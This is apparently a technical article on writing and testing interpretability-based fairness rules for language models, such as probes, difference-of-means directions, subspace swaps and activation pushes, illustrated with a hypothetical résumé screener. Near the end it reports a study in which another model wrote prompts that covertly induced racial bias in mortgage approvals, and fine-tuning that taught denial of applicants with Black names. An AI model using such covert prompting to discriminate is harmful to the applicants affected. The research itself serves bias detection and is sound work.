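Fel and colleagues require the average square to stay below a tolerance, because squaring keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. The same screener gets 25, 125 or 50 depending on the measure, so a tolerance means little unless the rule also specifies which measure it uses.

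With a nonlinear readout, one measure can show a violation where another shows none. Suppose Screener C gives 10 points per year of experience and subtracts 10 points if the sex number is above 2. At 1 and at 3, a tiny change in the sex number has no effect, so the gradient is zero for every applicant, but replacing Margaret's sex number with a man's raises her score by 10. Deletion can also falsely indicate a violation. If a readout treats 1 and 3 alike but gives a different score near 0, deleting the sex number changes the score even though no applicant has a sex number near 0.

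Swapping is the best choice for the employer's form. It uses values that real applicants have, and it gives an answer in points, the same unit as the form's tolerance.

### Which direction the rule should name

All this assumes that v is the right direction. An accurate probe's weights may be the wrong choice for v, because they give a direction for detecting the property, which may not be the direction in which the activations change with it.

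Suppose the first number in an activation is now the sex number plus the length of the résumé in pages, and the second is just the length. A probe can recover the sex number by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Now take a readout that adds the two numbers, with w = (1, 1). Since w·(1, −1) = 1 − 1 = 0, the readout satisfies a rule that w must be orthogonal to the probe's weights. But changing the sex while keeping the length fixed moves the activation along (1, 0), which changes the score. The difference of means gives the correct direction here if men and women submit résumés of the same average length. Fel and colleagues recommend it for this reason.

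If the women in the sample average one year more experience than the men, the difference of means in the original example becomes (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). Screener A would then violate a rule based on this difference, even though it uses only experience. Researchers who estimate v should therefore balance the sample on every fact the employer permits.

Some properties have no such direction. In the two-number example, the difference of means is (0, 0), so the rule has no direction to restrict, yet a readout that multiplies the numbers depends entirely on the group. A rule can cover this case by requiring the score to stay the same when both numbers are swapped at once with those of someone from the other group, but someone first has to discover that the two numbers matter together.

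### Rules for particular contexts and tasks

Many rules have exceptions. The theatre casting an actress may consider sex for that role, but not when hiring an accountant. Fel and colleagues handle such cases by multiplying each violation by a switch. Leaving out the details of how they use it in training, the total violation is the average over examples of

Σₖ 1(cₖ > 0) · ν(z, vₖ)²

Here cₖ measures how strongly the model represents context k, and 1(cₖ > 0) is 1 when that context is present and 0 otherwise. The direction vₖ represents whatever the readout must ignore in that context, and ν is one of the measures of violation, such as the swap. For the theatre, the context would be "this vacancy doesn't require a particular sex".

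They tried this on an image classifier for English springer spaniels, requiring it to rely on the dog's tongue when visible and on its ears otherwise. The photographs had no labels for tongues or ears, so they identified both with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a few learned features. Heat maps showed the trained classifier's attention moving from the tongue to the ears when the tongue was out of sight.

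In a similar test, the classifier had to recognise golf balls by the tee if there was one and otherwise by the ball. On images with a tee, hiding the tee lowered its score by about 27%, while hiding the ball lowered it by 7%. So the classifier mostly followed the rule, though the ball still had some influence.

The switch is the weak point because it relies on the model's own representation of the context. If the model wrongly represents an accounting job at a theatre as an acting role, the switch turns off the ban on using sex and gives no warning. When the employer already knows the context, as it does for a vacancy, the employer should set the switch itself.

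A rule can also depend on the task. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, require a feature to have zero effect on tasks where it is irrelevant and a non-zero effect on tasks where it is relevant. They wanted a model to stop associating occupations with race and gender but still recognise which names are typical of which group. Their measure of a feature f's effect on task T is

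IE(T, f) = log p(y | f) − log p(y | f set to 0)

where y is the first token of the model's answer. Suppose the model opens Margaret's letter with "Ms" with probability 0.98, and with probability 0.5 once the sex feature is set to 0. The effect on the letter is log(0.98/0.5), or about 0.67. If the probability of the score "50" is 0.3 in both cases, the effect on the score is log 1 = 0. This feature meets both requirements.

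The non-zero requirement separates this rule from ordinary non-reliance, which a model with all information about sex removed would satisfy. But a feature that only raises the probability of "Ms" from 0.50 to 0.51 meets the requirement, so the employer would do better to specify how often the title must be right.

The zero requirement can also miss a violation. If two features both represent sex and either one is enough to produce the score, setting just one of them to 0 doesn't change the score, so each feature passes when tested alone. The requirement has to apply to the features together.

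### When a model stops noticing race

Some evidence suggests that weakening a model's representation of a protected property can make its behaviour worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the language model Llama 3 before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harmful answers. They wrote 9,232 explicit and implicit prompts. The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, for example that "black" is related to "revolver". The implicit prompts asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

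In the 70-billion-parameter version, alignment reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.13%. On the implicit prompts, where random pairing would give 50%, it raised the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%. When names typical of Black and White Americans replaced the words "black" and "white", the aligned model linked the Black names with those concepts in only 38.5% of answers.

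To find out why, the researchers studied the version with 8 billion parameters. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question asking whether a masked word referred to race or colour. The aligned model was 52.2% less likely than the unaligned one to interpret the words as referring to race. They then replaced these activations with ones from a prompt that was plainly about race, and biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Further training on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered the figure to 42.4%.

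Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising race triggers the safeguards that a model learns in alignment, so a model that represents only colours applies none. This is still a hypothesis, because replacing activations showed that representing race reduces the bias, but not that safeguards are the reason. The training examples are weaker evidence, because some of their answers discussed racial disparities and may have taught the model caution directly. The study also covers only one family of models and one pair of ambiguous words.

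The finding counts against absence rules that target one interpretation of a word and leave its proxies in place. The aligned model represented race less, but it could still tell "black" from "white", and it still linked "black" with guns. The finding doesn't refute a stricter rule under which no probe could tell the two words apart, since the model would then have had no basis for pairing one of them with "revolver" more often. But such a rule would also stop the model from understanding sentences about black coffee. The study is also not a direct test of erasure, because no one in it set out to erase race.

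Non-reliance rules avoid this objection because they let the model keep representing race. But if the hypothesis is right, race affects the output through the safeguards, and a strict non-reliance rule would forbid that helpful effect along with the harmful ones. A conditional rule could let race trigger a refusal or a warning but not influence which words the model pairs. The résumé score needs no such exception, because an applicant's sex should not affect it.

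The pairings would also satisfy a rule against relying on race if the model based them only on colour. Sun and colleagues count them as biased because a reader could plausibly take them as racial, whatever the model represents. To prevent them, a rule would have to list the colour words as proxies for race.

### Choosing a form

Requiring that a property be absent from the activations makes sense when the model doesn't need the property, such as an applicant's sexual orientation, or when the activations will leave the organisation. He and colleagues chose absence because hospitals share activations from medical images with other researchers, and a hospital can't write a non-reliance rule for a readout that someone else will build later. An absence constraint should specify probes at least as powerful as any readout likely to be used on the activations, and state whether the property must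 be absent across the whole population or only among people who are alike in the relevant respect.

Non-reliance suits a known readout in a model that needs the property for other work, as the screener does. If the same readout may use the property on some occasions, the rule needs a condition. The employer could therefore add this to its form:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Form of rule | Non-reliance for the score. |
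| Test | At the chosen layer, replace the applicant's value along the sex direction with that of an applicant of the other sex, at every token of the résumé, and change nothing else. |
| Must still work | The letter uses the right title for at least 99% of applicants who state one. |

Screener B fails because the test changes every score by 10 points, and the form allows an average change of only 1. The sex numbers for women and men differ by 2, so a linear screener meets that limit only if w·v is between −0.5 and 0.5. To run the test on a real model, researchers first have to find the layer and the direction.

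## Finding where a language model represents the property

Researchers usually find a direction that represents a property in four steps. They build pairs of inputs that differ only in that property, then choose which tokens and layers to examine. They estimate a direction or subspace (the space that several directions span) from the activations there. Finally, they test it on cues and prompt formats that they did not use to find it, because a direction can separate the original examples perfectly while tracking something other than the property.

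### Building the pairs

For sex, a pair could be Margaret Hill's résumé and a copy under the name Martin Hill. The two names also differ in how common they are and how old the people who have them tend to be, so researchers need many names and many résumés. For race and ethnicity, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) started from voter records covering more than 136,000 first names. The researchers kept the 200 that were most distinctive of one group, as measured by a text-embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers. They inserted these names into 211 short biographies and changed nothing else.

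*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes subtracting one activation in each pair from the other and checking whether the differences point the same way. Suppose two pairs give differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average is (2, 0), and its direction accounts for 80% of the differences' total squared length. If no small set of directions accounts for most of the total squared length, the property may have no simple direction in that model. The method assumes that incidental differences average out. If every woman's name in the set is more common than the man's name it replaces, the "sex" direction will partly reflect how common a name is.

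The model must also associate the cue with the property. Keita and colleagues gave four models only an applicant's honorific and name and prompted them to guess race and gender. The models identified Arab names correctly in 93.5% of answers but Black names in only 45.8%. Pairs that rely on those Black names would mix applicants whom the model classifies as Black with others whom it doesn't. This would weaken the estimated direction and could shift it towards whatever else distinguishes the recognised names.

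### Choosing tokens and layers

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, searched for representations of race in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which decided whether to admit invented university applicants. The applications gave a name and qualifications but did not state race. Representations at tokens before the name can't reflect the name, but information about race may be present in several places after it. Nguyen and Tan examined every layer at the token before the name, the ten after it and the last three of the prompt.

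Nguyen and Tan scored each location by how often copying part of its activation from another applicant had the same effect on the decision as changing the name. In Gemma, the score reached 66% at the end of the name and 85% at the prompt's final token, in layer 10 of 18. They suspect that the name tokens scored lower partly because names differ in length, so a given position did not always hold the same part of the name. The model computes its answer from the final token, so any information that affects the answer must reach that token.

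The employer's test edits every token of the résumé, so it needs a direction that is valid at those tokens too. The tokens chosen for a probe can also reveal the answer. When Fel and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect a model giving in to a user, they used only the part of the reply before the answer letter, so that the probe could not rely on the letter.

Researchers often choose a middle layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer a little under halfway through each of three models, then checked ten depths. Averaged over three properties, detection at the chosen layer was almost as good as at the best depth.

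### Why a good detector can be a poor target

A linear probe is trained to classify activations, and it can easily classify its training examples correctly because each activation has thousands of numbers and a researcher may have only a few hundred examples. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression classified every training example correctly for all 148 concepts tested. Researchers can tell whether such a probe has learned anything general only by testing it on examples left out of training.

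*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a difference of means depends only on the two groups' average activations, whereas a logistic probe adjusts its weights to classify all the training activations. The two methods can produce very different directions.

Return to the résumés whose first number is the sex number plus the length in pages and whose second number is the length. Suppose lengths vary by about a page in the same way for women and men, and both numbers contain a little independent noise. The difference of means is (2, 0). Among linear probes, the best detector has weights proportional to

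Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within each group, a table of how much the numbers vary and how far they vary together. If Σ has 1.1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the weights are proportional to (1.1, −1). The probe subtracts the second number because that cancels the variation in length. If the variation follows a bell curve, it identifies sex correctly about 99% of the time, compared with 83% for a threshold on the first number alone.

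A readout can satisfy a rule against using the probe's weights and still give women and men different scores. A rule against using the difference of means would prevent this by forcing the readout's first weight to zero.

Real probes differ from the difference of means in this way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes that predicted whether a model would recover from a failed answer. The researchers multiplied each probe's weights by the covariance of the activations, which should give the direction along which the activations change with the property. The result was almost identical to the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The median cosine between the original weights and the difference of means was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.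 The weights also changed more than the difference of means when the researchers trained on different subsets of the questions.

Sadeghi and Becker compared detection with steering, which means pushing activations along a direction to change the output. They built a series of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best detector, and a large one gives the difference of means. In the résumé example, w_λ is proportional to (1.1 + λ, −1), so λ = 10 already gives nearly (1, 0).

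In all three models, directions near the detector end were best at recognising true statements and positive reviews. Along these directions, a random example with the property scored higher than a random one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, at the same level of disruption to unrelated text. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, so how much steering weakens when using a probe's direction depends on the property.

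Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire compared the directions as training targets. They again used the landbird and waterbird task, where they trained a classifier on photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird, and penalised it for relying on the background. The classifier reached about 90% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background when the target was the difference of means, and about 80% when the target was a logistic probe trained on the same balanced examples.

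They explain the gap by maximising the following quantity over directions v:

R²(v) × V(v)^γ

R² is how well position along v predicts the property, V is how much the activations vary along v, and γ sets the weight on variation. At γ = 0 only prediction counts, which gives the best linear detector. At γ = 1 the direction is exactly the difference of means. The detector was the worst target, at 61–63%. Performance levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2 and fell beyond that, as the direction turned towards variation unrelated to the background.

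They interpret this to mean that a detector often uses directions along which activations barely vary. Penalizing those directions still lets the readout use others that also carry the property and along which activations vary more. This is one experiment on images, and its difference of means came from the same birds pasted onto both backgrounds. Researchers can rarely build such closely matched pairs from résumés. It still makes sense for the employer to use a probe to check whether sex can be read from the activations, and to write the rule using a difference of means from carefully balanced pairs.

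### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search looks for the part of an activation that changes the output as the property would. It relies on interchange interventions, which copy part of one input's activation into another's. In Nguyen and Tan's version, it works like this:

1. Take a target applicant and a source applicant, who may have different qualifications as well as different names.
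2. Put the source's name on the target's application and record the model's decision. This is the decision to reproduce.
3. Run the two original applications and save their activations at one token and layer.
4. Within a candidate subspace, replace the target's activation with the source's. Leave the rest alone and let the model finish.
5. Compare the decision with the one from step 2, and adjust the subspace so that the two match more often over many pairs.

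If P is the projection onto the subspace, and h_t and h_s are the target's and source's activations, step 4 produces

h′ = h_t − Ph_t + Ph_s

Suppose the target is Margaret, with activation (3, 5), and the source is a man with seven years of experience, with activation (1, 7). If the subspace contains only the sex number, the new activation is (1, 5) and Screener B gives it 45. That is also Margaret's score under a man's name, so the search has found the right subspace. If the subspace contains both numbers, the new activation is (1, 7) and the score is 65, which is wrong. Using a source with different qualifications therefore makes the search less likely to select a subspace that copies the whole decision.

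Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches on new pairs. It reached 85% in Gemma but only 72% in Llama.

The method cannot find a property that the model represents but does not use. Screener A gives Margaret 50 under either name, so any subspace that leaves experience unchanged, even an empty one, reproduces the decision. A probe or a difference of means would still find sex in the activations. An employer that wants the property to be absent from the activations therefore needs another method.

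A large subspace can also take in unrelated information. Nguyen and Tan got their best results with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072. Researchers originally had to search for the right size by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that search with a mask learned during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general form of the method that first transforms the activation into separate blocks, one for each variable and one for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

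Even perfect accuracy does not prove that the subspace holds the intended concept. The original paper on the method, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), found a representation that perfectly matched whether one word's meaning entails another's, but further analysis split it into parts that recorded which words were present. A "sex" subspace could likewise encode individual first names instead of sex.

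### Sparse autoencoder features

With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to label the property beforehand, but somebody has to recognise it among the learned features afterwards.

Fel and colleagues had a language model identify features that represent medical tubes in chest X-rays, where a classifier can mistake the tube that treats a collapsed lung for the disease itself. They took the 120 of 12,288 features that best separated the two diagnoses and asked the model what each one highlighted. It identified 24 as clearly marking tubes, drains or similar lines. The researchers used these 24 to sort images and build an eight-dimensional subspace. This subspace contained nearly all of the direction they had estimated separately using labelled drains.

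Each feature has encoder weights, which measure how strongly it is present, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstructed activation. Fel and colleagues point out that the encoder works like a probe and the decoder more like a difference of means, so a rule about what the model relies on should use the decoder. The encoder can also learn not to respond when a related feature is present.

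The main risk is missing a property that the model represents and uses. Tripathy and Buckmann applied sparse autoencoders at four layers of their mortgage model and looked for features that differed between Black and White applicants with the same income, credit score and other relevant details. They found none related to race, although pushing activations along a race direction changed the model's decisions. They suggest that the model may spread information about race over many features, or that the autoencoders' size, about 16,000 features, was the problem. Failing to find race-related features is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores race.

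### Whether different cues measure the same thing

Most searches rely on one kind of cue, usually names. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested whether the choice matters. They gave three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2) about 14,400 questions asking for medical, salary or legal advice, and signalled race or gender in several ways:

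- a first name, from one of three published lists
- African American English, for race only
- an earlier conversation from a user in the relevant group
- a direct statement such as "User is a Black male"

For each question, they subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one, then correlated these shifts across questions. If all the cues for Black users measured the same thing, the shifts should have been similar.

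| Cues compared for the same racial group | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and direct statements | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

Different lists of names agree almost perfectly, but names may not agree with other cues for race. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while the shifts for users of one race correlated at 0.66 across different kinds of cue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the kind of cue mattered more than the race it signalled.

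The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding any name to a prompt may change the answer, regardless of the race the name suggests, and this would raise the correlation. A racial gap of the same size on every question would not lower it. The comparison of outcomes is stronger evidence. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice on identical questions, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

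Tonneau and colleagues then asked Llama to infer the user's race from each cue. It identified Black users 99.4% of the time from a direct statement, 14.8% from dialect, 4.8–11.5% from names and at most 1.7% from conversations. Otherwise it mostly answered White. Its answers to the advice questions followed the race it inferred more closely than the race the researchers had signalled.

The cues also differed in readability, which separately affected the models' answers. Earlier conversations raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, and African American English lowered it by about two thirds of a grade.

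The study did not examine activations, and the researchers warn that a model's guesses are not direct evidence of what it represents. For example, a probe might recover race from names that the model labels White by default. But the results undermine the idea that a direction estimated from one cue is "the race direction". A direction estimated from dialect might partly track short, simple sentences. If the model rarely takes names as signs of race, a direction estimated from names might mostly reflect other differences between them.

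The same problem arises with sex. In *It's How You Ask*, wording typical of women or men changed the models' responses, but the name at the end of the message did not. A rule based on a direction found using names could still let wording affect the responses.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users produce and controlling for other information in those cues. For the résumé screener, the employer could estimate one direction from names, another from women's and mixed colleges of similar standing, and a third from clubs and hobbies. If the three directions are similar, their average is a reasonable sex direction. Otherwise, the employer should remove differences in permitted facts, such as academic standing, and then apply the rule to the subspace the directions span.

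### Race cues in three models

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise racial and ethnic groups in toxic statements and in sentences from hospital notes. They searched the last four layers for individual units whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights, and identified the words that each unit made more likely.

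The information was spread over many units. In Llama, one unit linked to Asian people favoured "Chinese" and "Beijing", while another favoured surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". Other units related to language, colonial history or offensive stereotypes. The units also differed between models in what they covered and how selectively they responded. Units linked to Latino people were most active on text about that group in Qwen and Llama, but units linked to Asian and Native American people showed weak or inconsistent patterns.

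Direct and indirect cues only partly overlapped. When hospital notes stated a patient's race, the probes pointed to words such as "African" and "Asian". When the notes mentioned only a language or country, the probes for Black patients pointed to Haiti and the Caribbean. The probe for White patients pointed to Russia in all three models, because Russian was the most common language among White patients in the indirect data. A researcher who saw only the probe's accuracy might have concluded that it detected White patients in general.

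A single direction can combine thousands of units, so a property spread over many units can still have a single direction. The difference Hu and colleagues found between stated race and indirect cues is stronger evidence against a single direction. Their method may miss some units because it starts from probe weights, which can differ from the direction in which activations change.

The text that a direction responds to is also an imperfect test of what the direction represents. Fel and colleagues' direction for giving in to a user responded mostly to formatting and stock phrases, much as a random direction did. Yet by pushing a model along it, they could move the share of answers the model abandoned when challenged anywhere from 90% to 0%, while a random direction lowered that share only to 43%.

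An employer that switches models should estimate the direction again. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to learn linear maps between their three models, then used those maps to transfer directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, but the transferred differences of means kept 44–93% of their steering effect.

### When the prompt format changes

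Nguyen and Tan took Gemma's race subspace from the admissions prompt and tested it in three other settings. They set every applicant's value within the subspace to the average, which should reduce racial disparities without otherwise changing the decisions.

It seemed to carry over to hiring, where the measure of disparity fell by 63% and the acceptance rate rose by only four percentage points. But removing a random subspace also reduced the disparity by 46%. Much of the improvement may therefore have had little to do with race.

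The subspace failed when the researchers presented the same kind of university application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. Averaging within the subspace cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%, and in interchange interventions it did no better than a random subspace. With Llama, the interventions did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

It also failed when the application stated the applicant's race. Disparities fell, but averaging the entire activation reduced them about as much. Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants when only names indicated race, but 19% and 57% when the application stated it.

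Nguyen and Tan conclude that race representations are specific to the task setting. Alternatively, a subspace with a quarter of the activation's dimensions may have contained much besides race, including information about the format. Either way, the employer should estimate the direction with the prompt that recruiters use and repeat the tests whenever the prompt changes.

### Signs that the search found something else

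Sood recommends randomly splitting the pairs in half, estimating a direction from each half and comparing the two directions. He also recommends checking whether the direction tracks unrelated features such as length or sentiment. His framework allows researchers to conclude that a model has no clean subspace for the property, in which case they should not claim to have isolated it.

For the résumé screener, the following signs should prevent the employer from calling a direction "sex":

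| What it may track | Warning sign | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name frequency | It separates common women's names from rare ones. | Match the names in each pair by frequency. |
| Token identity | It works for the original names but fails for new ones. | Leave out some names, and whole kinds of cue such as colleges. |
| Income or class | Among women alone, it follows postcodes or expensive hobbies. | Vary signs of income while keeping sex fixed. |
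| Nationality or language | The words it favours are mostly places. | See whether one country dominates either group. |
| Length or reading level | It changes when someone simplifies the wording. | Rewrite both résumés in each pair to the same length and level. |
| Prompt format | It fails when a paragraph becomes a list. | Test every format that recruiters use. |
| The decision itself | Among women alone, it separates invitations from rejections. | Compare women and men who have the same qualifications and result. |
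| Chance | Two halves of the pairs give different directions. | Add pairs, and compare the result with random directions. |

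## Testing whether the model uses what it represents

Even a carefully estimated direction for sex shows only that the model encodes sex. To find out whether the score relies on it, researchers measure how the score changes when they change the input, remove sex from the activations, swap in another applicant's value, or shift the activations along the direction by a chosen amount. Each test gives them more control over the activations than the one before, but more control doesn't always give better evidence about how the model treats real applicants.

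### Changing the input

In the simplest test, researchers give the screener Margaret Hill's résumé twice, once with her first name changed to Martin. If the scores differ consistently across many such pairs, something about the names affects the score, though not necessarily the sex they suggest. If the average scores match, the name has no average effect with this prompt, but the women's college on the résumé could still have one. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so researchers should also count how many pairs change in each direction.

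Paired inputs also help estimate how large an effect to expect from a change inside the model. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had the language model Mistral-7B predict how groups of Americans, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, answer survey questions. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt brought the predictions only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, on a measure where the average error was 0.37. Robbani also swapped the outputs of one to three attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and the predictions did not change. Because replacing the whole identity had so little effect, replacing a small part of its representation could hardly have had a visible one.

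Researchers can also compare the activations that the two inputs produce. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, generated 50 sets of conversations that differed only in cues such as food, hobbies and cultural references, and ended each conversation with a request for five films. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users did not change any model's recommendations. For cues with strong effects, larger differences in activations usually accompanied larger changes in recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. This isn't yet evidence that the models relied on race, because the topic of a conversation about Kwanzaa could shift both the activations and the films, whatever the model infers about the user.

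### Removing the property

Yan and colleagues removed the average difference in activations associated with a cue from three models while the models wrote recommendations. This often suppressed the cue's influence better than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics. The prompt sometimes increased stereotyping. When a conversation contained cues for two properties, whether the researchers could remove one cue's influence and leave the other's intact depended heavily on the model and the property.

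If removing part of a representation changes the model's output, something in that part affected the output. It may not be the property researchers meant to remove, since Nguyen and Tan considerably reduced racial disparities by removing a random subspace. Researchers should therefore compare the result with removing random directions, and check that the model can still perform its other tasks.

If removing a property from a representation doesn't change the output, either the output doesn't depend on that property or the model has the same information somewhere else. Repeating the removal at every token and at several layers makes the second explanation less likely.

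### Swapping in another applicant's value

The employer's form already uses a swap as its test. If the direction is right, the resulting change in Margaret's score shows how much her sex affects the score at that layer.

*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes two useful controls. The researchers paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, then swapped a four-dimensional part of the model's activation between them. For the first control, they swapped a random four-dimensional part instead, to measure how much any disturbance of that kind changes the answers. For the second, they swapped the entire activation, to confirm that a change at that layer could affect the answer at all. For the résumé screener, replacing all of Margaret's activations at one layer with those from the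 Martin version should give exactly Martin's score, and the test has a bug if it doesn't.

Researchers also need to decide beforehand how small an effect counts as none. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), one intervention failed a check that the researchers had set in advance, so they drew no conclusion from it. In a follow-up experiment, the model's final answers changed little, but the researchers hadn't set a limit for a negligible effect, so they didn't treat this as evidence of no effect. The employer's form already has such a limit, an average of 1 point. An average change of 0.2 points, give or take 0.5, would fall within it, but the same change, give or take 3, would be inconclusive.

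*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrated that a swap can also change the output through a route the model never normally uses. Suppose Screener A's activations have a third number that is 0 for every applicant, and the score adds 10 times that number. Margaret's activation is (3, 5, 0), and a man with equal experience has (1, 5, 0). Both get 50 points, and changing only the sex number doesn't affect the score. Suppose the researchers mistakenly choose a direction that combines the first and third numbers equally, (1, 0, 1)/√2. Replacing Margaret's value along this direction with the man's changes her activation to (2, 5, −1) and lowers her score to 40. The test appears to show that sex matters, but the score fell because the swap changed the third number, which never varies among applicants.

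The risk grows when researchers search for a subspace that produces the effect they want. If the search can use any transformation of the activations, it can match any network to any procedure. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes two precautions: allowing only linear subspaces, and reporting only how far the chosen subspace outperforms simpler controls, including a random subspace.

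### Pushing the activations along the direction

A push adds some multiple of the concept direction to an activation. If the output changes, the rest of the model can respond to that direction. If even a large push doesn't change the output, and the model still answers sensibly, this is fairly good evidence that the output doesn't depend on that direction at that layer.

Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England used pushes to look for hidden bias in Google's Gemma-3-12B. They had the model approve or deny 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs,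 favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost 0 in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses. The lengths overstate the amplification because the activations also grow. The difference was about 1% of the size of an activation both at layer 24, where it starts to increase, and at layer 46, where it peaks.

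They next took 100 pairs and added the difference to the activations, or subtracted it, at 5 to 40 times its size.

| Names | Original decision | Pushed towards | Decisions that flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | Approve | Black average | Almost all 32, with the largest push in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black | Approve | White average | Few or none |
| White | Deny | Black average | Few or none |
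| Black | Deny | White average | Few or none |

When Tripathy and Buckmann pushed the model's representations of applicants with Black names towards the White average, those applicants kept their approvals, so the large push didn't simply make the model deny everyone.

Adding the difference at the last layers had little effect, although the difference was largest there. To check whether this late difference was noise, the researchers took it from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. Adding ten times the difference from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late layers still carry information relevant to the decision, but that the model has learned not to use it by that point. The difference is larger at layer 46 than at layer 24, so the same multiple makes a bigger change, which may explain part of this result.

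As a placebo, they calculated the differences between applications whose names came from the same racial group. These differences were much smaller, and pushes along them flipped far fewer approvals. The effect therefore seems to require names from different groups. However, each push was 40 times the difference, so the placebo pushes were also smaller. Placebo pushes of the same length would have been a fairer comparison.

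Two other models also approved both groups at similar rates. In Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry was reversed, and pushes worked best on applicants with Black names and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushes that had an effect also made the model's answers unreliable, so the test was inconclusive. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders on Gemma but found no feature for race, so this did not explain the results.

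### What a large push shows

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair decisions can mask a bias that tests of outputs miss. The main objection is that a large change to the activations shows only what a model could do. If the difference between names is 1% of an activation's size, 40 times that difference is about 40%, far more than any change of name produces. Even the smallest change Tripathy and Buckmann made was five times the difference between names. Changing the names in the applications had already tested the effect of that difference, and it produced no racial gap.

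A one-way effect doesn't show that the model treats real applicants unequally either. Suppose Screener D gives 10 points per year of experience and subtracts 40 points if the sex number exceeds 20. Real applicants have a sex number of 1 or 3, so nobody loses points. Adding ten times the difference of means to a man's activation turns (1, 5) into (21, 5), and his score drops from 50 to 10. Subtracting the same amount from Margaret's activation gives (−17, 5), and her score stays at 50.

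*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range, which can activate hidden pathways like this one. This is a serious problem for the claim that Gemma discriminates, but a smaller one for the claim that someone could make it discriminate.

Tripathy and Buckmann have more direct evidence for the second claim. They had another language model write instructions for the mortgage task that would reduce approvals for Black names without openly asking for bias. The most effective prompt favoured applicants whose presentation, "including name and regional markers", suggested "social credibility". Under that prompt, Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. Under another prompt that mentioned names, the rates were 24.4% and 2.8%. The gaps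 were only 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points under two prompts that didn't mention names. They also trained 5,888 of Gemma's 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs of applications, and the model learned to deny applicants with Black names.

The study therefore provides little evidence that Gemma discriminated under the original prompt, but its results are a good reason to repeat the tests whenever a lender changes the prompt. It also doesn't rule out that race had two effects on the decisions that cancelled each other out. Applying pushes of the natural size to one layer at a time could help detect such effects.

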